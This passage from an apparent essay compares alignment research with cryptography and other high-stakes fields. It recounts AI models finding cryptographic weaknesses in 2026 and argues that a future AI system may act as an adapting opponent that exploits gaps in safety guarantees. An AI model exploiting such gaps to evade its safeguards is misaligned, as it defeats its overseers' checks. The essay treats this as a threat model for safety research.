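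The third example is P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Computer scientists proved that three families of techniques could not settle it by themselves, so they can quickly reject many attempted proofs. Shimi thinks alignment researchers can use Bostrom's claim about competence and goals in the same way, to reject arguments that rely on competence alone.

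These examples help researchers reason about how hard the problem is, but they do not provide anything like a cryptographic guarantee. Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, explains one obstacle to such a guarantee. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker has a realistic amount of computation, and an attacker without that limit could break all of today's schemes. Nobody knows a comparable limit on what a future AI system could work out or do. Cryptographic proofs also leave out parts of the real world, such as a chip's power consumption, which attackers have used to recover keys. Shimi expects a strongly optimising system to find similar gaps.

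### The assumptions that failed in 2026

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message. It was a candidate for a US post-quantum standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who did not specialize in the area, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

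HAWK relies on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid would help an attacker, but had not established whether anyone could find one in HAWK's grid. The model found one, which cut the work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but restoring the intended security would require doubling the key size, which removes much of the scheme's appeal. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

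Other candidates had failed late in the review. SIKE, for example, was broken by an attack that took an hour on a laptop. The review is meant to find flaws before anyone uses a scheme, so finding the flaw in HAWK was partly a success for the process. But it is also a warning that two years of experts failing to break a scheme may be weak evidence that it can withstand a new kind of attacker.

Checking Mythos's work was sometimes harder than producing it. Anyone can run the HAWK attack on a computer and confirm that it recovers keys. The model also made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, 200 to 800 times faster, but that attack is far too large to run, so it can't be checked this way. Mythos found it in about a week, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes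 about anthropics new results* (2026), adds that an expert must confirm that even a computer-checked proof proves the intended statement.

According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size, and many other results assumed it. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new method tries every possibility, as older methods can, unless a puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, which is too many for any computer to store. So a foundation of the theory was false, but this doesn't directly affect any puzzle that people will ever solve with the new method.

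In a similar case, Anthropic published a quantum attack on 30 November against some of the lattice problems behind the new post-quantum standards. As the problems get larger, the number of operations it needs grows far more slowly than experts had believed possible. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that these problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers. At the sizes in use, however, the attack is much worse than older ones. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group expects improvements but cannot say whether they will ever threaten the standards.

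The weaknesses announced on 5 December are more serious, because they affect cryptography that protects the internet now. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect the new US post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot yet tell which assumption failed or by how much. Both plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

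Some experts had expected something like this. A week earlier, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that it would be "astonishing" luck if AI mathematicians found no weakness in any current protocol. In response to the wider worry that the foundations are crumbling, Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that confidence should rest on how well systems withstand scrutiny and adapt, never on the absence of attacks. Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks AI became good at this at about the best possible time, because the world is choosing new codes anyway. He thinks that would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems at once.

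Alignment researchers can learn from how cryptographers responded. The review group recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, making each one easy to replace, and having AI companies report what they tried, what resisted and how much effort they spent. Records of failed attacks on AI safeguards would be useful for the same reason, since the lack of a known break is weak evidence unless we know who tried to find one. However, alignment researchers have not agreed on even one equivalent of the other hard problems that cryptographers could fall back on, and they have no exact definition of a break.

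### The four fields on the same criteria

| | Alignment research | Climate science | Warheads | Waste repositories | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unobserved target | AI systems not yet built | A much warmer planet | An aged warhead exploding | Leakage over a million years | Attacks not yet invented |
| Governing theory | None | Strong, weaker for clouds | Strong, with fitted parts | Strong for decay, weaker for water and rock | Proofs from unproven assumptions |
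| Full-scale tests | Only of current systems | None of the target | More than 1,000, all old | None over the full period | Only against known attacks |
| Opponent that adapts | Possibly the system itself | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cost of a first failure | Possibly irreversible | Global, mostly gradual | Grave, but limited to one design at first | Local and slow | Severe, but often repairable |

Each of these fields has an unobserved target, but cryptography's is the most like alignment's. Climate scientists know what the future planet will be made of, and weapons scientists have the warhead available to study, but cryptographers have to allow for attackers with abilities that nobody has seen. In 2026, some of the attackers they had failed to allow for were AI models.

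None of the four fields has theory as weak as that of alignment research. Cryptography comes closest, because its proofs depend on assumptions that can suddenly fail, unlike conservation of energy. Climate science and waste repositories are closer to alignment research in lacking full-scale tests. Warheads are the poorest match in this respect because they were tested in the past, but those tests make them the best model for predicting the effects of small changes to a system that people already know well.

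Cryptography is clearly the best match for alignment research on the criterion of an adapting opponent, which is the criterion on which climate science does worst. The match is still imperfect, because a cryptographer's opponent is an outsider, while an AI developer trains the possible opponent and can inspect and change it.

Climate science is closer to alignment than cryptography is in how much harm a first failure could do. Shimi lists it with nuclear war and biological risks as a field where people cannot safely get things wrong and try again. Broken encryption can also do lasting damage. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that US adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. But engineers can replace vulnerable encryption, as they are now doing, which is not possible with the climate.
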